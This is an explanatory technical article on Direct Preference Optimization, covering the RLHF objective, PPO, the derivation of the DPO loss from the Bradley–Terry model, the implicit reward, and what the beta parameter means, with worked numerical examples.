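# Direct Preference Optimization: the beta parameter, the implicit reward and the limits of training without reinforcement learning

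## What is preference training, and what did DPO set out to simplify?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind the first instruction-following chatbots. RLHF trains one model to predict the human judgements, then trains the language model by trial and error to score well with that predictor. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements, with an ordinary supervised loss. Both methods have a parameter, beta (β), which in the equations sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point.

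DPO borrows most of its parts from RLHF, so RLHF has to come first.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

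$$\log \pi(y|x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position t and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Logarithms are necessary in practice because the probabilities become tiny: a response of 200 tokens at probability 0.5 each has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Because the log-probability is a sum over tokens, long responses have low log-probabilities more or less regardless of how good they are. The methods below therefore compare the log-probability of the same response under two models, and rarely use the raw number.

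The symbol π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are its responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated OpenAI's GPT-2 this way, and the later work kept its set-up nearly unchanged.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

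A pretrained model continues internet text, which is different from answering a question well. The usual first step in fixing this is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the log-probability of those responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made RLHF widely known (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). One copy of the fine-tuned model is then trained further. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, $\pi_{ref}$, which is used to measure how far the trained model has moved.

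Training a model to imitate human demonstrations has limits. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that maximising likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It trains the model to imitate the bad demonstrations as well as the good ones. Expert answers are also often harder to write than to recognise.

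So in the next stage, labellers see a prompt with two or more responses and say which is better. The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response $y_w$ (w for "winning") and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for "losing"). Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for absolute scores in early experiments, but people had trouble giving consistent ones. Rankings are also an efficient source of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

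### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

Labellers disagree with each other. The InstructGPT labellers, who had passed a screening test, agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A model of such data therefore has to predict a probability of preference, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which is mathematically the same as the Elo system for rating chess players. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds:

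$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward gap of 0 means a coin flip. A gap of 1 means that people prefer the better response 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. (The two 73% figures in this passage measure different things. If every pair had a gap of 1 and two labellers judged independently, they would agree only 61% of the time. Agreement of 73% takes a gap of about 1.7.)

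Two features of the formula are important for DPO. First, it depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. Second, it gives each response a single number, which is a strong assumption. A single number cannot represent a majority that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or two groups of labellers who want different things.

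Nobody observes the rewards, so RLHF fits a model to them. The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Training minimises this loss over the dataset D of preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reward} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier that chooses between two labels. Here, the classifier predicts which of two responses was preferred. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the loss on that pair is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 for a tie and 1.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point lower. Confident mistakes produce a large loss and confident correct answers produce almost none, so the gradient comes mostly from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost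 equally.

RLHF needs a reward model as well as human labels because the policy generates far more responses during training than people label. For a summarisation task, Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 labels, while the policy generated two million responses. The reward model scores the responses that no person reads.

### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, the goal is a policy whose responses score highly without straying too far from the reference model. In symbols, with $\pi_\theta$ for the policy under training and θ for its parameters:

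$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward. The average runs over responses that the policy itself generates, so the set of responses under evaluation shifts as training changes the policy. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

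$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right]$$

A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Averaged over the responses the trained policy generates, the log-ratio is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Multiplying by beta converts it into units of reward. If the trained policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference model does, the log-ratio is 2.3, and at β = 0.1 the response needs 0.23 more reward to offset the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts.

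The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is a fitted approximation. It was trained on responses that resemble the reference model's, and its scores are reliable only for similar text. Without the penalty, an optimiser will find odd text that scores well for no good reason, a failure called over-optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, used a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward for writing cheerful story continuations, and they explain that optimising it without a constraint would produce incoherent text. The classifier rates only how positive a passage is, so a passage can score well without making sense.

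The penalty also keeps responses varied, because it grows as the policy concentrates its probability on a single response. Without it, the best possible policy for a given prompt would produce the highest-scoring response every time.

In some tasks, the penalty also enforces requirements that the labellers don't judge. For story continuations, they judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on closeness to the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

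### The PPO loop

The objective is awkward to optimise because generating text means drawing discrete tokens, and one can't differentiate through a random draw to find out how a small change in the parameters would change the score. RLHF gets around this with reinforcement learning, which generates responses, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

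PPO keeps four models in memory. The policy is the model the developers want to produce. The reference model and the reward model are frozen. The value model, or critic, is trained along with the policy and predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in a response. Stiennon and colleagues started it from the reward model's parameters and kept it separate from the policy, because in a shared network the early value updates can damage the policy's pretrained abilities.

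One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, one token at a time.
2. The reward model assigns one number to each finished response. It gives no partial credit along the way.
3. The reference model computes the log-probability of every token in the response. At each token, the algorithm subtracts β times the difference between the policy's log-probability and the reference model's.
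4. The value model predicts the remaining reward at each token, net of those penalties.
5. The algorithm compares the predictions with what actually followed. The difference is called the advantage. If the value model predicted 0.4 at some token and the response went on to collect 1.0, the advantage is 0.6, and that token deserves a higher probability.
6. A gradient step raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest. A separate loss updates the value model towards better predictions.

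Then the policy generates a new batch, and the process repeats. At the batch sizes Ziegler and colleagues used, generating two million responses takes two to four thousand rounds.

The word "proximal" refers to a safeguard in step 6. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the policy no longer matches the one that generated the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability at generation time, and stops pushing the token's probability further once the ratio has moved past a set limit, such as 20%, in the desired direction. This clipping limits how far the policy moves within one batch, while the KL penalty grows with the policy's total distance from a fixed reference model.

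All of this takes computation. *RPEG* (2026), a paper on more efficient training systems, counts six model runs in every round: one to generate responses, three to assess them and two to train. Generation tends to be the slowest part, because a model can assess a finished response in a single pass but has to write it token by token. *Jet-RL* (2026) shows that generation time grows with the length of the response.

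Reinforcement learning also takes more memory than DPO. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) allots 18 bytes per parameter to a model in training and 2 bytes to a frozen one. Reinforcement learning uses two of each, which makes 40 bytes per parameter, or about 280 gigabytes if all four models have 7 billion parameters. DPO uses one of each, so it needs about 140 gigabytes. The difference shrinks if the reward and value models are smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with reward and value models of 6 billion, and by the same arithmetic the two extra models add only about 3%.

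Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer alternative to PPO, drops the value model. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. According to the survey, GRPO needs the same 140 gigabytes of memory as DPO, not counting any reward model. But GRPO still has to generate text throughout training, so avoiding that step is a more lasting argument for DPO than saving memory.

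### What DPO takes out

DPO keeps the preference pairs, the policy, the frozen reference model and β. It drops the separate reward model, the value model and all generation during training. The policy only assigns log-probabilities to responses already in the dataset, so DPO in its original form is offline, whereas PPO is online and learns from responses the current policy has just produced. The reference model's log-probabilities on a fixed dataset never change, so Lambert recommends computing them once in advance, after which the reference model can be removed from memory.

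In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues claimed that the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, "can be optimized exactly with a simple binary cross-entropy objective". This is a stronger claim than proposing a simpler method, because one can always avoid reinforcement learning by choosing a different goal. Their loss is the reward-model loss from above, with the reward model's score replaced by β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model.

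## How does DPO turn the RLHF objective into a binary cross-entropy loss?

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from the RLHF objective in four steps. They solve the objective for its best policy, rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, substitute that expression into the Bradley–Terry model, and fit the result to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood. The algebra requires only logarithms and one standard inequality.

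### Step 1: Solve the objective for the best policy

Take a single prompt x, treat the reward r as known, and suppose that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. The reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{ref}(y|x)\big)\Big]$$

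Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Writing r/β as log exp(r/β) then folds everything into a single logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, which is the reference model's probability for each response multiplied by exp(r/β). But a KL divergence compares two probability distributions, and these reweighted probabilities don't generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum fixes that. The sum is the partition function, Z(x), and the division gives a proper distribution, π*:

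$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In terms of π*, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y|x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference model and β, but not on the policy, so only the KL term affects which policy is best. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

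Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses and that β = 0.1:

| Response | Reward r | π_ref | exp(r/β) | π_ref × exp(r/β) | π* | β log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.103 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.003 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.097 |

The products add up to Z = 2.79, and dividing each by 2.79 gives π*. Response C goes from the least likely to the most likely, but A still has 18% of the probability, because the reference model produces it half the time and the penalty discourages large departures from that model.

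The last column is each response's contribution to the KL penalty. Subtracting it from the reward leaves 0.103 in every row, which is β log Z(x). We should expect equal values at an optimum, because if reward minus penalty were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) reaches the same solution this way, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. Zhao also points out that if the reference model gives a response zero probability, no reward can bring it back, because zero times anything is zero. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, but the probability of a whole response can be so small that the effect is the same in practice.

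The formula for π* is older than DPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls its structure classical in two earlier lines of reinforcement learning research, and applies it both to rewards fitted to human preferences and to rewards from automatic correctness checks.

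The formula for π* fits on one line, but it is impractical to compute directly because it includes Z(x), a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, and the sum needs a reward for each one. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. PPO avoids computing Z(x) by moving the policy towards π* through trial and error.

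### Step 2: Express the reward in terms of the policy

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula for π* gives

$$\log\pi^*(y|x) = \log\pi_{ref}(y|x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y) - \log Z(x)$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Step 1 derived the best policy for a given reward. With this equation, one can recover an unknown reward from its best policy by comparing the policy's log-probabilities with the reference model's, except for an unknown constant for each prompt. In the three-response example, the recovered values are −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097. Each is 0.103 too low, but the differences between them are correct.

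The recovered part is the implicit reward. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ in training, the definition is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. This is what Rafailov and colleagues meant by their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

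### Step 3: Substitute into the Bradley–Terry model

The reward formula still contains the partition function, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. For two responses to the same prompt, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y_1|x) - \log\pi_{ref}(y_1|x)\big] - \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y_2|x) - \log\pi_{ref}(y_2|x)\big]\Big)$$

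In the example, the true rewards of C and A differ by 0.2, and so do the implicit rewards (0.097 + 0.103). Both sets of rewards therefore give a 55% probability that a person prefers C to A.

The partition function Z(x) cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt. If labellers compared responses to different prompts, both partition functions would remain in the formula. If they scored single responses, Z(x) would remain because there would be no second reward to cancel it. Rafailov and colleagues extend the derivation to rankings of several responses with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response first, then the best of those left, and so on. All the candidates share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels in every choice. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that people use this version far less in practice.

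### Step 4: Fit the policy by maximum likelihood

So far, π* has been the best policy for the labellers' true reward, which is unknown. The last step replaces π* with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and looks for the parameters θ that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Maximising that probability is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, which gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

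RLHF uses the same loss to fit a separate reward model, then trains a policy to maximise the fitted reward under the KL penalty. DPO doesn't need this second step because $\pi_\theta$ is already the best policy for its own implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta$. If we substitute $\hat r_\theta$ into the formula for π*, the reference probabilities cancel and Z(x) equals 1, which leaves $\pi_\theta$.

### The loss as a classifier

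Most of the notation collapses if one collects the four log-probabilities into a single number, the margin Δ:

$$\Delta = \big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big] - \big[\log\pi_{ref}(y_w|x) - \log\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)\big]$$

The gap between the two implicit rewards is βΔ, and the loss on one pair is −log σ(βΔ).

Compare this with an ordinary binary classifier. The classifier outputs a number z, known as the logit, and σ(z) is its predicted probability that the label t is 1 and not 0. Its binary cross-entropy loss is

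$$-\,t\log\sigma(z) - (1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

In DPO, the label t records which of two responses people preferred, and the logit is βΔ. The loss lists the preferred response first in every pair, so t is always 1 and the second term is zero. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, describes the loss as fitting a logistic regression. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) sets aside the reference model and describes DPO as a classification problem over whole responses.

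DPO computes the logit from the same token probabilities that the model uses to generate text, whereas a normal classifier has an output layer for the label. Improving the classifier therefore changes the text that the model generates.

Because of the reference terms, the classifier's prediction also depends on how much the policy has changed the odds between the two responses relative to the reference model. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so Δ is 0 for every pair, the predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. This holds even for a pair where the reference model already makes the preferred response a thousand times as likely as the rejected one. To reduce the loss, the policy has to increase those odds beyond their starting value. Zhao therefore calls Δ the reference-corrected log-odds.

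### Does the substitution rule out any rewards?

The implicit reward depends on probabilities that must sum to 1, so it seems more restricted than a separate reward model, which can output any numbers. In the three-response example, no policy has implicit rewards of exactly 0, 0.1 and 0.2, because B and C would have to become more likely than under the reference model while A stayed the same.

Rafailov and colleagues answer this by grouping rewards into equivalence classes. Two reward functions r and r′ are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

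$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x) \quad\text{for some function } f$$

The rewards (0, 0.1, 0.2) and (−0.103, −0.003, 0.097) belong to the same class. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since the shift cancels in every comparison. They also have the same best policy, because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every exp(r/β) by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) removes it. Equivalent rewards therefore can't be told apart from preference data, but any of them can be used to find the best policy.

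Every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a positive probability (Theorem 1 in the DPO paper). The substitution therefore excludes no class. The proof starts with any reward in the class and its best policy π* from step 1. By step 2, subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref). This new reward is in the same class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt.

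Each class also contains exactly one such reward. Suppose two policies, π and π′, had implicit rewards that differed by f(x). Then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the multiplier must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

DPO in effect fixes the zero point of the reward scale for each prompt by requiring Z(x) = 1, so implicit rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. A response with an implicit reward of 0.5 may be worse than a response to another prompt whose implicit reward is 0.2. Zhao points out that the same is true of ordinary reward models.

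Theorem 1 assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some distributions, and the theorem does not guarantee that the one needed is among them.

The partition function also matters for PPO, even though PPO never computes it. Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z(x) as a kind of value for the prompt, and it equals the highest score any policy can reach on the penalised objective. Subtracting it from the reward would not change the best policy, but without some such baseline, the gradient estimates in reinforcement learning can be very noisy. DPO needs no baseline, whereas PPO uses one learned by a value model, which can be difficult to train. Some earlier work instead subtracted the score of a human-written response, in effect estimating β log Z(x) from a single sample.

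### The gradient

The derivative of log σ(u) is σ(−u), and the reference model's log-probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out when one differentiates Δ. The gradient of the loss is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\,\beta\;\cdot\;\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\;\cdot\;\big(g_w - g_l\big)\Big]$$

Here $g_w$ is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability under the policy, and $g_l$ is the same for the rejected response. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. The difference in brackets gives the direction of the update, which pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight σ(−βΔ) is the probability that the current policy, treated as a classifier, assigns to the wrong ranking of the pair. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, and approaches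 1 for pairs the policy ranks badly wrong and 0 for pairs it has learned. β multiplies the whole update and also sets how quickly the weight changes with Δ.

This example uses one preference pair and β = 0.1, the default setting of Rafailov and colleagues. The reference model assigns a log-probability of −50 to the preferred response and −48 to the rejected one, so the rejected response is about 7 times as likely. After some training, the policy assigns them log-probabilities of −45 and −58.

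The preferred response has a log-ratio of −45 − (−50) = 5 and an implicit reward of 0.5. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −58 − (−48) = −10 and an implicit reward of −1.0. The margin Δ is 15 and the implicit reward gap is 1.5. The policy's predicted probability that people prefer the first response is σ(1.5), or 82%. The loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, and the weight from 0.5 to 0.18.

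These changes in log-probability make the preferred response about 150 times as likely as it was and the rejected response about 22,000 times less likely. If both responses are 50 tokens long, however, the average token in the preferred response becomes only about 11% more likely, and the average token in the rejected response only about 18% less likely.

The loss and the weight for other margins, still at β = 0.1, are:

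| Margin Δ | Reward gap βΔ | Predicted preference for y_w | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −1.5 | 18% | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The weight shrinks the updates from pairs the policy already ranks well. Without it, every pair would keep producing full-strength updates, and because a log-probability has no lower limit, the rejected response could keep losing probability indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing the weight can make the language model degenerate. Their evidence is an unweighted baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. When they trained a model this way to summarise Reddit posts, its sample summaries broke down into repetitions of the word "when". They kept the baseline for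 a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

This is good evidence that the update needs some limit, but weaker evidence that it needs this particular weight. The reference model affects the gradient only through σ(−βΔ), so removing the weight also removes the reference model from training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The published evidence for the collapse is also limited to a handful of sample outputs.

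### What a training step computes

For each preference pair, DPO needs four log-probabilities, those of the preferred and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Each takes one pass through a model, with no sampling. In Lambert's chapter, the loss takes four lines of code. The first two subtract the rejected response's log-probability from the preferred response's, first for the policy and then for the reference model. The third subtracts the reference model's difference from the policy's to get Δ, and the fourth multiplies Δ by β and applies the logistic loss.

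Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of one millionth by default, though they raised β to 0.5 for summarisation. Hugging Face has the same two defaults today. The learning rate is low even for fine-tuning, and researchers took a while to discover that DPO needs this. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that the paper came out in May 2023 and that researchers didn't work out the right data and settings until about the autumn.

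During training, the Hugging Face software logs the average implicit reward of the preferred and rejected responses, the average gap between them, and the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. The pair above would contribute 0.5, −1.0 and 1.5 to the three averages and count toward that share.

In the original recipe, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference model and have people label which one they prefer. In practice, developers usually want to reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from a model they don't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the dataset's preferred responses and using the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the model that produced the responses. They did this for Anthropic's dialogue dataset, starting from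 Pythia-2.8B, a small open model.

### What the derivation assumes

The claim that DPO optimises the RLHF objective exactly rests on these assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one reward function behind all the labels. Swamy and colleagues adopt this assumption for most of their analysis, but they call it unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters.
- β is positive, and the reference model gives every response a positive probability.
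- The policy can be any distribution over responses, or at least the network can represent the best one.
- Training finds the minimum of the loss.
- The data are adequate. The loss depends only on responses in the dataset, while the optimum in step 1 ranges over every response the model could write. The pairs therefore have to be numerous and varied enough to determine the reward gaps between responses.

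Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same solution if optimisation is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and the network can represent the best policy. Their result holds for any dataset, however small or narrow. Adequate data are needed for a separate claim, that this shared solution is optimal under the labellers' true reward. If the data are poor but the other conditions hold, DPO and RLHF would arrive at the same wrong policy.

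## What does beta mean in the equations?

β multiplies the KL penalty in the RLHF objective and the margin Δ in the DPO loss. The derivation makes these the same number, yet they seem to pull in opposite directions. A larger β makes it more costly to leave the reference model, but it also makes the classifier react more strongly to any given change in the policy. The two descriptions turn out to agree at the exact optimum, so assume for now that the conditions listed above hold and that training gets all the way there.

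### The temperature of the tilt

The best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. β has the same place in the formula as temperature has in statistical physics. Differences in reward hardly affect the probabilities when β is high and dominate them when it is low.

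Take a prompt with only two responses. The reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.8, and their rewards differ by 1, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that 73% of people prefer the better one. The odds under the best policy are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{better})}{\pi^*(\text{worse})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times \exp(1/\beta)$$

The table gives the results for several values of β. Its last two columns are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. One nat of margin changes the odds between two responses by a factor of 2.7.

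| β | exp(1/β) | Probability of the better response | KL from the reference model | Margin Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.9998 | 1.61 | 10 |
| 0.01 | $10^{43}$ | almost exactly 1 | 1.61 | 100 |

At β = 1, the best policy still produces the worse response more often than not. The reference model is four times as likely to produce that response as the better one, so the better one becomes more likely only when exp(1/β) exceeds 4, which requires a β below 0.72. This threshold depends heavily on the reference model. If the reference odds against the better response were $e^{20}$ to one, which is possible for long texts, β would have to be below 0.05.

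As β goes to infinity, exp(r/β) goes to 1 for every response and the best policy becomes the reference model. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a real network may not reach this limit, because putting all its probability on one valid answer is often easier than reproducing the reference model's spread over all of them.

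As β falls, the margin on a pair keeps growing while the KL divergence levels off, so a huge margin doesn't have to mean a huge KL. Once the policy almost always gives the better response, the KL can't rise above −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats, but the margin can still grow because the worse response can always become less likely. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the margin grows tenfold and the KL changes by about 0.002.

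These values of β can be interpreted only if the units of the reward are known. Multiplying the reward and β by the same constant leaves r/β unchanged, and therefore the best policy too. *IncentRL* (2026) concludes, for penalised reinforcement learning in general, that β = 1 "has no universal interpretation as a balanced regime". In DPO, the Bradley–Terry model sets the units, because a reward gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time. This makes it possible to say how strongly a given β amplifies people's preferences.

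Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work this out for two responses. If a share p of people prefer the first response, its probability under the best policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{ref}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

and the same formula with 1 − p applies to the second. Suppose the reference model is indifferent and 80% of people prefer the first response. At β = 1, the policy gives that response 80% of the time. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the odds of 4 to 1 to the tenth power, about a million to one, and the policy gives it 99.9999% of the time. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 100. Slocum and colleagues put typical choices of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so at the exact optimum, ordinary settings nearly eliminate minority preferences.

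Without a KL penalty, the best policy would be even less diverse, so it is slightly odd that they blame the penalty for this loss of diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives a better explanation: the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly determine the target distribution, which tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak.

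Slocum and colleagues are right that β controls both how sharply the policy favours high rewards and how much weight the reference model gets. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, raising β from 0.1 to 1 makes the policy more varied, but it lowers the probability of the better response too far, from 0.9998 to 0.40, although 73% of people prefer that response. They propose splitting the KL penalty into two terms with separate coefficients. α sets the size of the reward for variety in the policy's responses, and β sets the size of the penalty for responses that are unlikely under the reference model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the better response gets a probability of 0.70. Setting α = β gives ordinary DPO.

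### The slope of the classifier

DPO predicts that a person will prefer $y_w$ with probability σ(βΔ). Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that β is here the inverse temperature of a binary classifier. It sets how steeply the prediction rises with the margin. Solving for the margin that gives a predicted preference p yields

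$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

To predict an 80% preference, the policy needs a margin of 1.4 nats at β = 1, 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 139 at β = 0.01. This means its odds of producing the preferred response rather than the rejected one must be 4 times, about a million times or about $10^{60}$ times the reference model's. Even a factor of $10^{60}$ can build up from much smaller changes over many tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens and the change is spread evenly, each token of the preferred response becomes about 41% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 29% less likely. At β = 0.1, both changes are around 3.5%.

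So β is a temperature in the formula for the policy and an inverse temperature in the classifier. There's no contradiction. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive the margin at the optimum directly from the RLHF solution, and it equals the reward gap divided by the KL coefficient. Multiplying that margin by β gives the reward gap back. A classifier with a tenth of the slope needs ten times the margin, and its prediction is the same. At the exact optimum, in other words, β has no effect on the preferences the model predicts. It affects only how far the policy has to move to express them. (If the labels are unanimous, logit(p) is infinite and no finite margin is enough at any β.)

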